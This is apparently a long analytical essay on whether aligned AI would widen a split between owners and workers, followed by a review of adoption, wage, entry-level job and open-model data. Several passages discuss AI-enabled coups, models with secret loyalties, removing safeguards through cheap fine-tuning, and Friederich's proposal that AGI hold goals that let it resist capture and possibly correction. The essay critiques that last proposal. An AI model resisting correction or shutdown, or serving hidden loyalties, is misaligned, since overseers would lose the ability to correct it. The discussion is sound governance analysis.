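The philosopher Simon Friederich draws the more radical conclusion that liberal democracies should not aim for intent-aligned AGI at all, and he proposes symbiosis instead. He argues that the operators of an obedient and vastly intelligent system could use it as a weapon, or to run a dictatorship that no opponent at home or abroad could overthrow. A dictator might also delegate more and more to the system until people lost control after all.

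Friederich borrows a distinction from Bostrom between transition risks, which arise while the world moves from one condition to another, and state risks, which last as long as a condition does. Misalignment is mainly a transition risk, because it nearly disappears once developers know how to align AI and do so. Abuse of aligned AI is mainly a state risk, because even if the first operators are kind, power may corrupt them or their successors may be worse.

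Suppose, with invented figures, that misalignment poses a one-time 20% risk and that abuse of aligned AI poses a 1% risk every year. The total risk of abuse passes 20% after 23 years and reaches 63% after a century. But if the yearly risk starts at 1% and halves each year as institutions adapt, the total never reaches 2%. Friederich's claim that catastrophic abuse is probable in the long run therefore depends on institutions failing to reduce the yearly risk.

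Friederich considers several ways democracies might reduce the risk. Rival AGI operators could keep one another in check, but attacks using AGI might be covert and deniable, so deterrence would lack the clear line that a nuclear strike crosses. Democracies could ban AGI, but they would struggle to define and enforce the ban, and other countries could carry on. They could also reserve AGI for elected leaders and limit what those leaders may do with it. Friederich objects that a system aligned with a leader would offer no resistance if the leader ignored the limits. He compares such a system to an army that puts the leader's wishes above the law.

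Under symbiosis, AGI would have enough goals of its own to resist capture by any individual, and it would serve society across generations. Friederich models it on constitutional courts and on institutions such as universities, whose norms help them resist powerful people who want to impose an ideology on them. People would accommodate some of the system's preferences, perhaps about how they organise markets or whether they crowd into big cities, and it would contribute to their welfare and respect their rights. It could be publicly or privately owned, as power grids are.

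Friederich also argues against building obedient AGI first and converting it later, because the people who controlled it would by then be very powerful and would have to give up that power voluntarily. This is a good reply to anyone who expects to solve alignment now and settle the distribution of power afterwards.

The weakness of symbiosis is that a system able to resist a president who plans a coup might also resist a parliament that wants to correct the system's mistakes. Judges retire and voters can amend a constitution, but a superintelligence might not let anyone replace it or change its rules. Friederich accepts that some people would call his proposal alignment in a broader sense, and it is closer to value alignment than to leaving AI unaligned. He has since come to think that the world may have to slow AGI development radically for any of this to turn out well.

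### Power without the cooperation of other people

Kulveit and colleagues expect machines to end rulers' dependence on soldiers, officials and staff. Replacing people with copies of one system would also change how likely anyone is to refuse. If an unlawful order needs twenty officers, each with an independent 10% chance of refusing, the chance that all twenty obey is 12%. If twenty copies of one AI model replace them, and the copies all decide alike with the same 10% chance of refusing, the chance that all twenty obey is 90%.

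The 2025 article *AI-Enabled Coups*, by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, examines how a small group could use AI to seize power. Forethought draws three dangers from it:

- Developers could make AI systems loyal to an individual leader and not to an institution.
- Systems could have secret loyalties that nobody else is able to detect.
- A small group could have exclusive access to AI that is very good at strategy, hacking or designing weapons.

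None of these requires the AI to malfunction. A system with a secret loyalty is aligned in a sense, since it reliably serves somebody, though not the people who think they are in charge. In an online discussion of the coup research, one participant said a successful AI-enabled coup would be evidence that alignment was working, because an AI capable of taking over a country would have handed power to the person who asked for it.

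A coup would take away the Riveras' votes, the main leverage they had left after losing their jobs. They could end up in much the same position without anyone breaking the law. Forethought describes a company or country that develops superintelligence and must decide whom the system should obey. The obvious choice is the project's own governing board. If the system and its copies soon do more than 99% of the economy's work, that board decides what happens to the world next, including whether to return power to elected governments.

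To prevent this, Forethought recommends that several companies supply an army's AI and that more than one branch of government oversee it. Security should be tight enough to limit what even a company's senior executives can do with its models. In the example of the twenty officers, dividing the work among four unrelated models would lower the chance of full obedience from 90% to 66%, but that is still far worse than relying on people. Training one model to refuse 99% of the time would lower it much further.

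### Whether it matters who is in control

Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, argues that the main danger of superintelligence is the power it would confer, whether a human or a machine used it, and that people who debate whether it will escape control are missing this. Nielsen, a researcher at the Astera Institute, is mainly worried about mass destruction, not inequality. But the argument is relevant to a split in humanity because it treats alignment as a subsidiary goal, which can help but can also get in the way of the real goal if people pursue it alone.

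Nielsen's main example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano developed it, and it made ChatGPT much more polite than earlier chatbots. This helped ChatGPT succeed, which drew huge sums of money into a race towards superintelligence. Companies will keep paying for this kind of alignment because customers want well-behaved products. There is no similar market for institutions that could govern the companies, so Nielsen thinks people should usually choose to work on those instead. His test is whether the work makes AI companies more central or builds capacity elsewhere in society.

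Nielsen thinks that even with perfect alignment, either one organisation would use its aligned superintelligence to achieve totalitarian dominance, or others would build their own and some of them would come into conflict. Totalitarian dominance would be the most extreme split possible, and conflict could be a catastrophe for everyone.

The AI safety researcher Steve Byrnes objected that if a single dominant system is coming anyway, alignment is the goal. Nielsen replied that companies would supply plenty of alignment without extra help. Nielsen added that alignment work has probably meant a dominant system could arise sooner, while making it less likely that one will, and called the question complicated.

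The claim about incentives is convincing. A landlord will pay for an agent that follows instructions, but not for one that considers whether landlords have too much power. The claim that alignment research does harm overall is less clear, because a slower race would have helped only if people had used the extra time to improve governance. Nielsen's two concerns also conflict, because giving many people access to powerful AI would make a split less likely but put destructive abilities in more hands. Nielsen supports open models only tentatively and admits to having no complete solution.

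### Aligning the economy first

In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) blame the economic system. They argue that an economy devoted to endless growth is not aligned with human wellbeing or the environment, so nobody should expect the AI it produces to be aligned with them either. They think developers who build AGI in such an economy would train it to pursue exponential growth, and that it might come to treat people as resources. They quote the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who expects the rich to replace workers with AI and keep the profits: "That's not AI's fault, that is the capitalist system."

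The authors belong to the post-growth school, which wants rich countries to stop pursuing GDP growth. Instead of maximising output, they favour satisficing, which means meeting several needs adequately without pushing any single aim to the extreme. They think an AI told to ensure that everyone has enough, within environmental limits, is less likely to cause a disaster than one told to maximise GDP.

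The argument is stronger for a split than for a loss of control. It is weaker for loss of control because companies mostly train AI to satisfy customers, not to raise GDP, and a system could misunderstand "enough for everyone" as badly as it misunderstood "growth". But an obedient system takes on the aims of whoever pays for it. If a firm must cut its wage bill to survive, its perfectly aligned AI will help it do so. The paper's analysis of 417 occupations finds that AI now threatens many satisfying jobs, such as teaching and therapy, whereas estimates from 2013 had mostly put less satisfying jobs at risk. This finding helps identify who stands to lose, but it doesn't show that a growth economy produces misaligned AI.

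O'Neill and colleagues don't think redistributing income would be enough, because it would leave differences in wealth, and therefore in power. They want to turn the leading AI companies into non-profit bodies under collective ownership, and they see a strong case for national or international control, perhaps through an institution like CERN, the European physics laboratory. Collective ownership would deal with the Halls' dividends, but a government that owned the only advanced AI would have the exclusive access that makes a coup easier. O'Neill and colleagues try to address this danger by proposing to spread authority among many bodies and involve citizens directly.

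It also favors AI that works as a tool over AI that acts on its own. This might protect people better than a change of owner. If a system can only give advice, soldiers and officials still have to carry it out, and they could refuse.

### Whether a published specification could bind the operator

The most practical reply is that companies already train AI to refuse some orders. The specifications Alexander cited against Lermen can put certain rules above any customer's wishes, so a model obeys customers only within those limits.

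OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) begins with principles for every use of the company's models. Nobody may use the models for persecution, mass surveillance or creating weapons of mass destruction. OpenAI also promises not to allow their use for "targeted or scaled exclusion", undermining human autonomy or "eroding participation in civic processes". A coup would presumably violate several of these principles.

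A chain of command with five levels of authority sits below the principles. Root rules come only from the specification, and no message can override them. OpenAI can add system rules for particular products. Developers who build applications on the model rank next, followed by the users of those applications, and then by guidelines that context alone can override. If instructions conflict, the model should follow the higher level, and if two root principles conflict, it should do nothing.

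This protects people much better against extreme abuse than in everyday dealings. Suppose the landlord with 400 flats builds a chatbot on OpenAI's model. The landlord is the developer and the tenant is a user, so the landlord's instructions take priority unless a higher rule forbids them. OpenAI gives developers broad latitude because it trusts that those who restrict users too much will lose out to competitors. But tenants choose a flat for its price and location, and few would move out over a bad chatbot.

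OpenAI revised its Model Spec on October 29, 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover, while remaining faithful to human intent and oversight. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two versions and found the red-line principles unchanged and the chain of command fundamentally the same. The new version puts more emphasis on lawbreaking as a reason for root rules. It also prohibits models from getting round a prohibition by delegating the forbidden task.

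Emphasizing the law would help against a general who plans to arrest the legislature. It would help less against a government that first changed the law, or a dictator whose orders are the law. Friederich's preferred standard, respect for human and civil rights, would cover these cases, but somebody would have to decide what those rights require.

The specification also puts OpenAI in a special position. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that OpenAI writes the document, sets the boundaries and trains the models to respect them, while developers and users give directions inside those boundaries. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) rejects AI whose benefits or control belong to a few people. This commitment is welcome, but the company could rewrite it. Publication makes it harder to do so unnoticed, since anyone can compare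 versions, as Mowshowitz did. Even so, developers and users may not know about OpenAI's system messages, and outsiders can't easily check what instructions a company gives a model reserved for its own staff.

Other people can also remove the limits. Nielsen expects armies and intelligence agencies to build less restricted versions, and cites research in which a few hundred dollars of extra training undid much of an open model's caution about biological weapons. So a specification can prevent misuse of a company's own service but may not stop a government or a well-funded group that runs a model itself.

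### Whether good values would be safer than obedience

Forethought argues that an AI with good moral character could improve its operator's decisions. Most people would rather have a president with principled advisers than one with cronies, and a principled AI could similarly question a selfish plan. If it also refused to help with a coup, it would restore some of the protection that soldiers and officials used to provide. It might be more reliable than they were, because every copy would refuse. These refusals would also protect the rich, including the shareholders whose factories Borretti imagines a government seizing.

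Forethought would like AI to be uncertain about morality and motivated to work out what is good. A system with a slightly wrong way of reasoning about morality might correct itself, whereas one with slightly wrong values would probably try to preserve them. But Forethought doubts that companies will build such AI. Companies want predictable judgements that stay close to the status quo and don't cause political controversy. A model trained to make such judgements might defend elections, but it would probably also defend the existing distribution of wealth.

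Value alignment can also conflict with corrigibility, an AI's willingness to be corrected or switched off. If an AI lets its makers change anything, they could remove its objection to coups, but an AI that protects its objections might also resist having a mistake corrected. OpenAI leans towards corrigibility. Under its new specification, as Mowshowitz describes it, the model should warn people about bad decisions without substituting its own judgement, and support oversight, correction and shutdown. He contrasts OpenAI's rules of action with Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which emphasises character and virtue. Testers can check fairly easily whether a model follows a rule, but good character might help more when somebody seizes power in a way that nobody thought to prohibit.

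The conflict would ease if several independent institutions had to approve any change to the AI's most important refusals. People could still correct the AI, but no executive or president could do it alone. Those institutions would need access to the training process, because otherwise they couldn't check what the developers had changed before approving it.

None of this makes unaligned AI a safeguard. A ruler who knew that the machines might disobey would have some reason to keep human soldiers, but an overconfident ruler might use the machines anyway. The participant quoted earlier from the discussion of AI-enabled coups points out that people attempting one would have to trust their AI and could not easily use other humans to control it at the same time. This would make it easier for a misaligned system to seize power for itself. Friederich's proposal would not automatically avoid this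 problem either, because AI with goals of its own protects people only if those goals are good for them.

### Which kind of alignment would help

Aligning AI only with its operator would not narrow the split and would probably widen it. The Halls' company could use it to replace the Riveras and out-negotiate them over rent, and a government with the same kind of AI could ignore their protests.

An AI that refused to follow unlawful orders or take part in attacks on elections would help the Riveras keep their votes, which give them a chance to change the tax law or claim a share of the company. The AI would not redistribute anything itself, because it would also respect the Halls' legal right to their shares.

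An AI with good values could do somewhat more by telling the Halls, or the government, that an arrangement was unfair. If it moved the shares on its own judgement, though, both families would depend on that judgement. Alignment with society as a whole could narrow the gap and give the Riveras a say in how the AI behaves. But people would first have to agree on how to combine the two families' wishes, and the Riveras would have much more power to insist on a fair method while somebody still needed their work.

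## What adoption, wages and prices show so far

Economists can partly measure whether anybody still needs the Riveras' work. The views described so far disagree about that, and about whether AI is already widening the gaps between people. The evidence comes from records of who uses AI, experiments on who does better with it, payrolls, job surveys and the prices of AI models. Nearly all of it describes people working with AI, so it is a much better guide to the next few years than to full automation.

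### Who uses AI

The broadest figures come from Microsoft, which estimates how many people aged 15 to 64 used a generative AI product (one that produces text, images or code on request) in a given period. It adjusts anonymised data from its own software for differences between countries, such as how many people are online. MediaPost's *Microsoft Tracks AI Adoption, U.S. Stalls* (2026) reports that the latest release, from September, covers 147 economies.

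| Period | Global North | Global South | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second half of 2025 | 24.7% | 14.1% | 10.6 points | 1.75 |
| January to March 2026 | 27.5% | 15.4% | 12.1 points | 1.79 |
| April to June 2026 | 28.8% | 16.2% | 12.6 points | 1.78 |

The first two rows come from Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026) and *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026). The third comes from *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026) ("Microsoft report: 18.8% of working-age people now use AI"), on the Chinese news site 凤凰网.

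Microsoft calls this a widening divide. The difference in percentage points has grown, but the ratio has hardly changed, and in the latest quarter use grew slightly faster in the South relative to its starting level. The difference in points would also grow at first if poor countries were following the same path a little later. For example, if use in two countries goes from 5% to 15%, 35%, 60%, 80% and 90% in successive years, but one country starts a year after the other, the difference between them grows from 10 points to 25 and then shrinks back to 10. Microsoft's figures fit this pattern, but they would also fit a world where use in the South levelled off at 30%.

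Using AI is also different from owning it. The United States hosts most of the industry, yet 33.0% of its working-age people used AI in the second quarter, which ranked it 21st, compared with 64.3% in Singapore. Leicht argues that the main divide is between countries that can tax and switch off the data centres and countries that can't. If so, high use in Singapore does little to close it.

Anthropic's figures for its own model, Claude, show a steeper divide. In September 2025 Anthropic found that a country with 1% higher output per person had about 0.7% more Claude use per person. Singapore used Claude 4.6 times as much as its working-age population would predict, and Nigeria a fifth as much. In January 2026 Anthropic found little sign that poorer countries were catching up, but American states were converging fast enough to reach equal use per person within two to five years if the trend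 held. That suggests access spreads quickly where people share a language, a currency and decent internet. Claude has unusually many programmers among its users, though, so these figures may exaggerate the gap in AI use generally.

OpenAI's data are more hopeful. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) found that use was growing fastest in low- and middle-income countries. In ChatGPT's first months, about 80% of users with recognisably male or female names had male ones. By June 2025, less than three years later, slightly under half did.

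Education made more difference to what people did with ChatGPT. Among users whose education the researchers could match, work accounted for 37% of messages from people without a bachelor's degree, 46% from those with one and 48% from those with further degrees. The study covered only consumer accounts, and the gap would probably be larger if it had included accounts that companies buy for their staff.

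All these series have a serious weakness because they count users rather than how much each person uses AI. A student in Lagos who asks one question a month counts the same in Microsoft's figures as the landlord who runs 400 agents all day. AI companies' records also can't show what happens after people close the chat window. Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) acknowledges this and adds first results from a survey, launched in April, that asks people how AI is changing their work and the opportunities open to them. A survey of a company's own users still misses everyone else. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Monroe, 2026) describes a nationally representative survey of American workers, which avoids that problem but covers only one country.

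### Who does better with the same tool

In the best-known early experiments, weaker workers gained the most from AI. Noy and Zhang (2023) gave 453 professionals short writing tasks, such as a press release or a delicate email, and let half of them use ChatGPT. That half finished 40% faster, and graders rated their work 18% higher. People who had done badly on an earlier task improved the most, so the gap between good and bad writers shrank.

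Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond found the same in a real workplace. They followed about 5,000 customer-support agents at a software company that introduced an AI assistant in stages. Agents with the assistant resolved 14% more complaints an hour on average. New and less skilled agents resolved 34% more, while the rate for the most experienced barely changed. The assistant was trained on past conversations, including those of the best agents, so beginners could learn their methods from it. Dell'Acqua and colleagues found that GPT-4 improved the work of below-average management consultants by 43% and that of above-average ones by 17%. But on a problem the researchers had chosen because GPT-4 handled it badly, consultants who used the model were 19 percentage points less likely to get the right answer.

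Otis and colleagues found that AI advice can widen gaps in performance, although the results above led many people to expect AI to make workers more equal. They gave a random half of 640 small-business owners in Kenya a business adviser built on GPT-4, which the owners could message on WhatsApp. On average, it made no clear difference to revenue or profit. But owners who had been doing well before the experiment improved by just over 15%, while those who had been doing badly did about 8% worse.

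Both groups had asked similar questions and received similar advice, so the difference came from which suggestions they picked and how they carried them out. Someone answering complaints can often send the AI's reply as it stands, but a tea seller told to cut prices, advertise and add a new product has to know which of these suits her stall. The weaker owners seem to have chosen worse. If this explanation is right, AI narrows the gap between people when it supplies a finished answer, but favours those who are already capable when it supplies options. A related finding in Anthropic's January report is that Claude gives more sophisticated answers in places where people write more sophisticated prompts.

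The evidence that the most skilled workers gain most from AI is weaker than it once seemed. A widely discussed 2024 paper reported that AI had helped top materials scientists far more than their colleagues, but MIT disowned the paper in May 2025 because the university had no confidence in the data.

All of these experiments used models that are now more than three years old, so they can't settle whether current models would help weaker or stronger owners more. A current model might ask the tea seller about her costs and tell her which suggestion to ignore, which would help weaker owners most. It might also run whole projects for people who know how to delegate, and that would help stronger owners.

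A bigger problem with using these experiments to predict a split is that they compare workers only with one another, so they would miss a gap opening between workers and shareholders. Suppose a new support agent resolves two complaints an hour and an experienced colleague resolves four. With an AI assistant, the new agent resolves three and the colleague still resolves four, so the gap between them shrinks. Then the company gets a system that resolves complaints alone for 50 cents each. It would now pay the two agents at most $1.50 and $2 an hour. Their pay is closer together than before, but the savings go to customers and to shareholders, who aren't in the experiment's sample.

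Trammell and Patel predict a gap between workers and owners, so equalising effects among workers are not evidence against their prediction. The trials do count against the separate worry that only experts would benefit from AI while jobs last.

### Jobs for beginners

If an AI assistant lets a beginner do the work of someone with more experience, a company might train more beginners or decide it needs fewer. The best evidence that companies are deciding they need fewer comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which uses records from ADP, an American payroll company. The sample covers between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers a month, at firms that appear in ADP's data every month from January 2021 to June 2026.

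They rank occupations by exposure, a score for how much of the work a language model could do or speed up. Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the most exposed two-fifths of occupations and grew by about 10% in the rest. Young people's employment in the most exposed occupations was 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the rest (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). The shortfall was 15% in data up to July 2025. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

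Young workers who already had jobs mostly kept them, but companies hired fewer new ones. Young workers' employment fell mostly in occupations where people mainly ask Claude to do a task for them. In occupations where people mainly use Claude to help with their own work, employment was flat or rising, especially for older workers. This pattern is the strongest reason to suspect that AI is a cause, because high interest rates or the end of remote work would not obviously produce it.

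But Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim to have shown that AI is the cause. In a slightly different sample that goes back to 2018, employment of young workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by 18 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth. Adjusting for the share of workers with degrees in each occupation halves the difference to 9 points. Adjusting for interest rates and working from home as well reduces it to 8 points, which is no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. Exposed jobs tend to be graduate jobs, so it's hard to tell a slump caused by AI from a general slump in graduate hiring. The two groups had also diverged at times before ChatGPT, particularly during the pandemic, and the gap is larger in ADP's data, which lean towards big firms, than in national surveys.

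Government records give some support. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a working paper from the US Census Bureau, finds that initial employment fell by 5 percentage points and earnings by 13% for new graduates from the subjects most exposed to AI. Earnings fell partly because graduates moved into lower-paying industries.

Other studies find very little effect. *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) used the government's monthly household survey to measure recent graduates' unemployment in June, July and August 2026, when many of them look for a first job. Their rate did not jump compared with earlier summers, and it did not rise significantly relative to the rates for older graduates or young people without degrees. Counting people who had stopped looking but still wanted a job added nearly two points to the rate, but this broader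 rate did not increase significantly in 2026.

These findings conflict less than they seem to. A computer science graduate who takes a job in a café earns less but isn't unemployed. Fairlie and Wu looked mainly at recent graduates as a whole, whereas the Census figures cover those from the most exposed subjects. The household survey reaches few recent graduates each month, so a modest rise in their unemployment could go unnoticed.

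### The whole economy and the labour share

Nobody has found large job losses across the economy. Yale Budget Lab's *Evaluating the Impact of AI on the Labor Market* (2025), by Martha Gimbel and colleagues, measured how quickly the mix of occupations had changed since ChatGPT's release. The mix was changing a little faster than in earlier periods, but the change had begun before AI tools spread. If AI were replacing people at scale, the most exposed jobs should make up a shrinking share of employment, but exposure had no visible connection with employment or unemployment. Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now* describes the result as broad stability over 33 months. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators June 2026 Update* (2026) includes Yale's newer results, which again find little or no link between exposure and total employment.

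Brynjolfsson and colleagues also find that employment grew overall. In their payroll data, it rose by about 6% from November 2022 to June 2026, and by about 4% in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the sample, so a sharp fall in employment among some of them barely affects the total.

These young people are mostly graduates, who on average earn more than other workers. If fewer of them get good jobs, the pay gap between graduates and everyone else could narrow. But if young people can't enter the professions, those without inherited money would also find it harder to save their way into Milanović's homoploutic class, even while ordinary measures of wage inequality improved.

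The evidence on pay is mixed. Brynjolfsson and colleagues find that firms have changed how many young people they employ but not base pay. By contrast, Edlich and Slok (2026), in *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, compared 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025 and found no effect on employment, but real wage growth after 2023 was 6.7% lower in occupations where people use Claude heavily. It was 10.7% lower for the lowest-paid quarter of workers, with no significant effect for top earners. They estimate the total loss at $28 billion a year for 5.8 million workers, or about $4,800 each.

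If that is right, AI is already widening the gap between high and low earners. The finding deserves some caution, because it rests on only about two years of data after the change, and it would be surprising if chatbots did the most damage in low-paid service jobs. The paper was also written by employees of Apollo, an investment firm. Still, ADP's data lean towards large surviving firms, so they could miss falling pay elsewhere.

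The labour share bears most directly on the ownership argument. The Bureau of Labor Statistics put it at 53.8% for American business outside farming in the third quarter of 2025, the lowest since the series began in 1947. It was above 60% around 2000, and most of the fall came before ChatGPT. A further fall would also be hard to interpret. Companies that sell chips and computing power have made enormous profits from the AI boom, and those profits raise capital's share of income even if the companies' products haven't yet replaced any workers.

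None of this can show what would happen if machines did every task. In the ownership argument, workers keep their bargaining power as long as firms need them for something, so total employment could look healthy until quite late. Korinek and Suh's *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024) models an economy in which wages can rise for a time and then collapse, and the figures on that path could look reassuring for years. A slump in hiring beginners might be an early sign of this, or it might pass as companies work out what to do with young staff.

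### What a given ability costs

Whether unequal access lasts depends on how fast prices fall. Stanford HAI's 2025 AI Index reports that a model as good as GPT-3.5 on a standard test of general knowledge cost $20 per million tokens in November 2022 and 7 cents by October 2024, a more than 280-fold drop.

The most capable models have not become cheaper in this way. Anthropic now charges $40 per million output tokens for Mythos 5.2, twice the price of GPT-3.5 in 2022. Newer models also tend to write more tokens per task because they reason at length before answering. As the newsletter Interconnects notes, costs drop sharply once an open model can do a task, while the best closed models keep making new and more valuable tasks possible. A tenant can therefore expect to get last year's agent for almost nothing, but may never be able to afford the one the landlord uses.

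The lag between open-weight models and the frontier is a good measure of this, because an open model limits what anyone can charge for the same ability. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compared scores on a common index on December 3. The leader, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. The best open model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, a level Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. Several earlier open models had trailed by two to six months at launch.

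Other estimates vary:

| Estimate | Lag of the best open models |
|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| Epoch AI, earlier average | 3 months |
| *How far behind are open models?*, public tests | 4–6 months |
| The same analysis, private tests | 8–10 months |

The difference between public and private tests is worrying because developers can train a model towards questions already on the internet, so public tests may understate the lag. Private tests are probably closer to what a user would notice on an unfamiliar task.

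It's also unclear whether the lag is shrinking. *How far behind is open-source AI?* finds that it peaked near ten months in December 2024 and has since fallen to between two and three and a half months. *How far behind are open models?* finds that it was smallest in January 2025, just a month after the peak in the first paper. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* explains that comparisons over several years are difficult because the tests that separated good models from bad ones in 2023 are of little use for judging the models of 2026. It's safest to say that the lag has been somewhere between a few months and most of a year, with no clear trend.

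Even if open models stay the same number of months behind closed ones, the gap in ability can grow. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) measures ability by the length of task, in hours of human work, that a model completes half the time. It puts closed models 4.4 months ahead and finds that their task length doubles every 5.5 months, so they can handle tasks about 1.7 times as long. If closed models manage 12 hours, open ones manage about 7. Eleven months later, with the same lag, the figures would be 48 and 28, widening the gap from 5 hours to 20. Mozilla, which campaigns for open models, also finds that open models' task length is doubling faster, every 3.9 months. At those rates open models would catch up within a year, but the small number of models makes this projection uncertain.

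These comparisons leave out models that companies keep to themselves. Raschka notes that labs may have reached the same scores earlier in private. Selected organisations had Mythos Preview in April 2026, about two months before the public could buy anything similar, so the public was further behind the best system than any published lag shows. Running free weights also requires expensive hardware. Ergo has about 1.1 trillion parameters, which would take up some 550 gigabytes of memory even when heavily compressed, so most people would have to rent it from a company that could cut them off.

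### Telling a temporary gap from a lasting one

Most of the figures above measure a gap at a single point in time. To learn whether a gap will last, researchers would need to follow the same people, or the same kind of lag, for years.

| What to measure | A temporary gap | A lasting gap |
|---|---|---|
| Years by which firms in poor countries trail in using AI for their main work | Steady or falling | Rising, or use levels off lower |
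| Earnings at 35 of people who graduated in 2023–2026 | Level with earlier graduates | Still well below |
| Months between a company's first use of a model and public access to an equal one | Steady or falling | Rising, or release stops |
| Capital share as firms add machines | Levels off | Keeps rising |
| Years of average pay needed to buy an average portfolio of shares | Steady | Rising steeply |

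The earliest test is whether the graduates in the Census paper catch up. Oreopoulos, von Wachter and Heisz (2012) found that Canadians who left university in a recession earned about 9% less at first, and that the loss faded over roughly ten years as they moved to better employers. If the graduates in the Census paper recover at a similar pace, their bad start will resemble the effect of a recession. If they are still 13% behind in 2036, or if each new class starts further behind than the last, the entry-level jobs that lead to better ones have probably disappeared.

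Researchers could start collecting most of this now. The government already holds the tax and payroll records needed to follow graduates, and *What can federal data collection tell policymakers and researchers about artificial intelligence* (Monroe, 2026) sets out what existing federal surveys can contribute. The *California AI-Unemployment Tracker (CAIT)* (Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues, 2026) uses unemployment insurance claims to follow job losses linked to AI. The release lag is harder to measure because only the companies know when they first used a model. They could publish that date and the model's test scores once the model goes on sale, when this would reveal little to competitors.

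Workers' leverage is the hardest thing to measure, and it could disappear even as incomes rose for decades. One useful sign would be the share of government revenue that comes from taxing wages, since a government funded mostly by those taxes needs people to be able to work. Another would be how well employers can operate during a strike. If a hospital can run normally for a month without its nurses, Ms Rivera has lost most of her bargaining power, whatever her salary.

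## How the two problems compare as tasks for governance

To keep AI under control and also protect Ms Rivera's bargaining power, a government would need different laws and experts for each task, and it might have only a few years for both. How it should divide its effort depends partly on how likely each failure is and what the government could do about it.

### What 272 experts expected by 2030

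*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct comparison of the two risks. It used the Delphi method, in which experts give anonymous ratings, see one another's ratings and reasons, and can then revise their own. The 272 experts came from 37 countries, and most worked in universities or other research organisations. They rated 24 risks in September 2025 and could revise their answers in October and November, and 214 of them completed all three rounds.

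Experts rated only the risks they knew about. For each risk, they spread 100 percentage points across five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, to show how bad they thought it would get by September 2030. Catastrophic harm meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in costs, or comparable intangible damage, such as a worldwide collapse of democracy. They rated each risk twice, once assuming business as usual and once assuming that governments and organisations take pragmatic, cost-effective precautions.

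| Risk | Experts in the field | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | With precautions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 120 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 80 | 18% | 11% |
| Misalignment | 125 | about 17% | 9% |
| Competitive dynamics (racing) | 68 | 16.6% | 7% |

Power centralisation here means that AI concentrates power and wealth among those who own or control it, so it is the category closest to a split of humanity into tiers. Inequality and unemployment were a separate category, with an 11% chance of catastrophe even after precautions.

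The experts therefore thought a catastrophe from power centralisation about as likely as one from misalignment. The 95% confidence interval for power centralisation runs from 12.1% to 24.8%, so the one-point gap between the estimates is not meaningful. They expected precautions to remove nearly half the risk from misalignment and about two-fifths of the risk from power centralisation, a difference that is also too small to support much of a conclusion. Their written comments are more informative. One expert called power centralisation perhaps the hardest risk to reduce, because the companies that develop AI are often the best placed to capture its benefits. Another said that pragmatic precautions address safety but don't address competition, and that antitrust cases move slowly.

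The percentages are hard to interpret because the threshold for catastrophe is low enough to group very different outcomes together. One expert noted that if a million software engineers earning $100,000 each were out of work for a year, the scale would count this as a catastrophe even if AI was making society better off overall. Human extinction falls in the same category. So when experts gave power centralisation an 18% chance, some may have imagined a world dictatorship and others a few bad years for the labour market. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that authoritarian lock-in might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million.

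The categories also overlap. "Dangerous capabilities" includes harm done by misaligned AI, so the misalignment figure may leave out part of that problem. "Power centralisation" includes unfair distribution of benefits. One expert who rated it was thinking of large AI companies driving new ones out of business, which would mostly hurt investors. Different people rated each risk, and people who volunteer for a survey like this may worry more than their colleagues. Forecasters with good track records often give much lower chances of extreme outcomes than specialists do.

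Five years is also a short time to judge whether humanity has split into tiers. By 2030, ownership could be far more concentrated than it is now, but nobody could know yet whether children born in the lower tier would stay there.

### Where the tasks differ

| | Misalignment | A split |
|---|---|---|
| Is there a technical fix? | Perhaps | Only for parts of it |
| Can people measure success? | Poorly, if models recognise tests | Well for wealth, poorly for leverage |
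| Who has to act? | A few developers, and governments that can bind them | Legislatures in many countries |
| Do those able to act gain from failure? | They gain from haste, but lose if control fails | Often yes |
| How fast could it become irreversible? | Possibly very fast | Usually over years, faster after a coup |
| Do people agree on the goal? | On survival, yes | Much less |
| Can people repair it later? | Perhaps never | Yes, while they keep leverage |

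Alignment is at least partly an engineering problem, and if researchers find a training method that works, other developers can copy it. In an April 2025 talk, *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, Yoshua Bengio proposed building AI that predicts what will happen but has no goals of its own. Such a system could check each action a less trustworthy AI was about to take and block the harmful ones. Bengio is a computer scientist at the University of Montreal and chairs the International AI Safety Report, which summarises the evidence for governments. He said in Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026) that he really didn't know whether anyone would solve alignment before transformative AI arrives.

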